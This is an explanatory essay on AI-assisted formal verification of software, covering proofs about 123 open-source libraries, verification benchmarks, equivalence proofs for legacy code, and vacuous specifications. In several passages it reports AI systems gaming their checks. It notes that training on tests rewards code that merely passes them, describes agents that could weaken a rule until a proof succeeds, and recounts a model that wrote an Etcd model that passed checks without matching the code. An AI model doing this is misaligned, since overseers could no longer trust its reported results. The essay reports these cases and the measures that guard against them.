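A proof checker would reject this version, however, because it computes the wrong fee for two kinds of balance. If a customer is in credit by 4,567 cents, Fortran turns −68.505 into −68, while the specification requires −69. And if the program stores whole numbers in 32 bits, the largest it can hold is 2,147,483,647, so 15 × *b* overflows on any balance above 143,165,576 cents. The proof succeeds once the specification limits *b* to between 0 and 143,165,576 cents, but somebody then has to make sure that no other balance reaches the routine.

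A sample of 3,000 random billing records would usually expose a missing exemption but would probably contain no balance above 1.4 million. A computer could try all 1.4 billion permitted inputs to this routine, but a routine that took three such balances would have about 3 × 10²⁵ combinations.

In languages such as Lean and Rocq, the proof contains every step, and a small program called the kernel checks it. In Dafny and Verus, the programmer writes the specification and some hints, and an automatic solver fills in most of the steps. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calls writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects any invented step and the model has to try again.

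The checker can have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a false statement. A checker is still far less likely to accept a wrong proof than tests are to accept wrong code, and the larger risk is that the specification is wrong.

### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

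Until recently, proofs took too much work for most teams. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of C.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Anthropic and Theorem turned the existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input up to 64 MB. The proofs cover 239 fuzz tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic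 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

Some libraries needed repairs before any proof was possible. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML reader libexpat, let certain inputs cause writes outside the program's memory. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, which no person will read, so confidence in them depends on the checker and the specifications.

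The comparison with seL4 shows how much less work proofs now take, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification requires. The library proofs rule out crashes but not wrong answers. Claude proved more about a few programs. It showed that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python. On 1.7 million random programs, the interpreter agreed with the standard version of Python 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known edge cases.

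The guarantees assume a model of the computer and operating system, and they do not cover threads, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware. Software that the proof assumes is correct can also contain errors. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a verified implementation of zlib and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run.

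For owners of old systems, the method's most useful feature is that it works on compiled code, so nobody has to rewrite the program in a language designed for proofs. But the project used RISC-V, a processor design with a public formal description. Applying the method to a COBOL program on a mainframe would require a comparable description of the mainframe.

### Benchmarks of verified code

The libraries show what a large project can do with targets it chooses, while benchmarks measure a success rate. The best benchmark scores have risen very quickly. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built EasyProver, in which agents running Claude Fable 5 split a proof into parts and pass them to other agents. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. The table's earlier scores for AlgoVeri and CLEVER come from *Goedel-Code-Prover*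 (2026), which used a specialized prover. On VERINA, the best score reported when the benchmark was introduced in 2025 was 4.9%, and a system from the company Harmonic resolved 96.8% of the tasks the same year. For DafnyBench, the 2024 score comes from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) and the later one from *AxDafny* (2026).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Earlier score | Later score |
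|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (Lean) | 189 | 96.8% (2025) | 100% (October 2026) |
| AlgoVeri (Lean version) | 77 | 62.3% (March 2026) | 100% (October 2026) |
| CLEVER (Lean) | 161 | 54.0% (March 2026) | 79.0% of 143 tasks (October 2026) |
| NTP4VC (Lean version) | 600 | 3.0% (January 2026) | 99.5% (October 2026) |
| DafnyBench (Dafny) | 782 | 68% (2024) | 92.7% (June 2026) |

The October scores and Harmonic's score are slightly generous because they include tasks where the system disproved the statement as well as tasks where it proved it. On NTP4VC, whose tasks come from existing verification projects, the statement was proved in 588 of the 597 resolved tasks.

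Success rates used to depend heavily on the language. On AlgoVeri, which poses the same problems in three languages, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) attributes a similar gap on another benchmark to the automatic solvers behind Dafny and Verus. EasyProver's results suggest that Lean's lack of such automation no longer limits the best systems on problems of this size.

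Because the established benchmarks were nearly solved, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one, AEGIS. A model writes a solution to a programming problem in Rust, a tool translates it into Lean, and a model writes statements about the result. The proofs must handle details such as numbers that overflow and positions outside a list. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. It proved 84.1% of the statements about edge cases but only 31.0% of those that set out a full contract for the program, the kind a billing team would want. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since a model wrote them.

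A verified program can also be too slow to use. AxDafny produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems, but only 6 of them passed the contest's tests. Another 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. The programs had been automatically converted to Python, which may explain some of the delay, but the specifications included no speed requirements.

### The case for proofs in coding benchmarks

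Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require a proof with each program, because tests can't rule out every error and training on tests alone rewards code that merely passes them.

Their main evidence was that Claude Opus 4.6 could prove correct only about a fifth of its programs that had passed VERINA's tests. They expected critics to reply that a better prover would close this gap. They answered that VERINA's exercises are at the easy end of software, and that harder programs would widen the gap again. The October results support both sides. EasyProver resolved every VERINA task, although it worked on fixed statements and did not have to write the programs. It left nearly half of AEGIS unproved.

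They also wrote specifications for six real bugs from SWE-bench projects. One was in a SymPy function that lists derangements, which are rearrangements in which no item keeps its place. The faulty code compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given the list [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0], in which nothing has moved. The project's tests still passed. The specification has a single rule, which requires every position in an accepted rearrangement to differ from the original, and [1, 0] breaks it. The six specifications had a median length of 28 lines.

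This shows that a short specification can separate wrong code from right code, but the researchers already knew the bug when they wrote each one. They also picked the six clearest from about twenty attempts. The derangement rule covers only the mistake in question, so it would accept a function that rejects every rearrangement.

Amrollahi and colleagues answer the objection that specifications take too much work by arguing that a benchmark needs each one written only once and can reuse it for every model. A company has fewer chances to reuse a specification. Writing one for a late fee is worth the work only if the company changes the late fee again.

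### Old code without a specification

For most legacy systems, nobody has written a specification. A team can still prove general safety properties, such as freedom from memory errors, because these apply to any program. The Anthropic and Theorem project did this, and the same approach would work on a billing system. But the late-fee routine would satisfy these properties even without its exemption. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) makes the same point about logic bugs, which break a program's unwritten rules and seldom trigger the failures that automatic tools detect.

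When a team is translating old code, it can prove that the new version equals the old one:

```
for every b and d in the allowed range:
    new_fee(b, d) = old_fee(b, d)
```

The proof doesn't require anyone to know why accounts starting with 9 are exempt. If the rewrite omits the exemption, the statement that the two routines match is false. An account starting with 9 that owes 67 cents is a counterexample, because the old routine charges it nothing and the new one charges it a cent. Running both programs would reveal this difference only if somebody tried such an account. Like a characterization test, the proof preserves the old program's mistakes.

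The closest large-scale example of this is Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, an AI translation of all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean. A translation always has to preserve meaning, so the team could define correctness once instead of writing a specification for each statement. The work took about two person-days, while Theorem Labs estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years. However, a textbook written in Rocq is an easy starting point because every statement already has an exact meaning.

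Programs in everyday languages need an extra step that connects the code to the logic used in the proof. Category's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a team that proved properties of a model of the balance checks in the Monad blockchain, and later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model. The team found the first bug while modelling the design, before anyone had written the code. Axiom extracts a formal model from production code, takes the specification from an independent source where one exists, and proves that the two are equivalent.

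AEGIS uses a mechanical tool to translate Rust into Lean, and the researchers ran both versions on the same inputs to catch translation errors. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 passed every stage. The pipeline excludes programs that keep state between calls, as nearly every billing system does.

None of these projects started from COBOL or Fortran. An equivalence proof for the Fortran routine would need a formal description of the language, including what happens when a number overflows. It would also have to treat every value in the COMMON block that affects the fee as an input. If an AI model writes the formal version of the old code instead, the proof applies only to that version, which may not match the code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which Claude had to write a formal model of Etcd, a database. Claude essentially reproduced the model in the appendix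 of a well-known paper on the underlying method. That model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real program.

A team can also ask a model to infer a specification from the code. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that, on 110 programs, 106 of the generated specifications were logically equivalent to those of experts. But a specification inferred from faulty code requires the fault, just as a test written from that code does. A specification inferred from the old late-fee routine should include the exemption, and the billing clerk can then read the rule in one line and say whether it is right.

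### Specifications that are wrong or empty

A proof is only as good as its specification, and several groups have measured how often specifications fail. It is easy to write one that is too weak to rule out wrong code. For example, if the late-fee specification requires only that the fee is not negative, a routine that never charges anyone will pass.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an earlier team's method for generating verified programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for the HumanEval exercises. But 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what the result should be, so Dafny checked little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification. The 1.9% figure overstates the problem, because it doesn't count useful conditions written directly into the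 program, and the example in the earlier team's prompt had no such condition either.

Vempaty and colleagues' system required every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the verified Rust programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Auditors found similar error rates in code that had only passed its tests, although the tasks were different. A wrong specification is the most likely cause of the failures, but Vempaty and colleagues warn that a failed test does not prove this.

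The most dangerous errors in a specification are omissions. In a contest problem described in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a program has to find the best rectangle by a certain measure. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only a valid rectangle, so a checker would approve a program that returned any valid one. Misuse of the specification language is less dangerous because it usually causes a visible error. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) found that such misuse accounted for 54% of a sample of wrong specifications by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5.

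A specification can also be empty because no input satisfies its conditions. Tolmach and Klaus give the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). A model translated this into Lean with *x* as a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim became provable. Similarly, every routine would satisfy a late-fee rule that applied only to accounts whose first digit is greater than 9.

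People make these mistakes too. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit the 161 human-written reference specifications in CLEVER. They judged 80 wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. The best agents wrote valid specifications for up to 98.8% of the tasks, though this figure rests largely on the agents' own judgment. Symbolic Software (2026) found a professional example in a cryptography library whose formal specification computed a different function from the official standard. The error dated from August 2024. The proof that would have compared the code with the specification was marked as assumed, so the checker never examined it, yet a status file listed the component as verified.

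### Testing the specification

One remedy is to test the specification as well as the code. *VerusEval* (2026) uses cases with correct outputs, which the specification must accept, and cases with wrong outputs or invalid inputs, which it must reject. For the late fee, the specification should accept 68 cents on a balance of 4,567, reject 69 cents, and reject a negative balance. The wrong outputs matter most because an empty specification accepts every correct output. *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore measures how many altered outputs a specification rejects as well as how many correct outputs it accepts.

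These tests work only if someone knows which outputs are wrong. If the old routine is the only source of that knowledge, the tests can still catch a specification that is weaker than the code it came from.

A team can also prevent the prover from editing the statement it has to prove. EasyProver has this restriction, and a separate check rejects proofs that contain gaps or rely on unapproved assumptions. These measures stop an agent from weakening a rule until the proof succeeds, but they do not help if the rule was wrong from the start.

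Amrollahi and colleagues think people should review specifications because they are easier to review than tests. A specification is one explicit statement, while reviewers have to guess the purpose of a test suite from examples. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, agree that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. A clerk could check the late-fee rule more easily than 3,000 test results. But if the rule omits the exemption, she may not notice, because she has to remember it herself.

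An equivalence proof reduces that risk for a team that is translating its system. It shows that the new routine behaves the same as the old one, regardless of what the clerk remembers. The inferred specification is only a description for her to read, so a mistake in it could mislead her but would not change anybody's bill.
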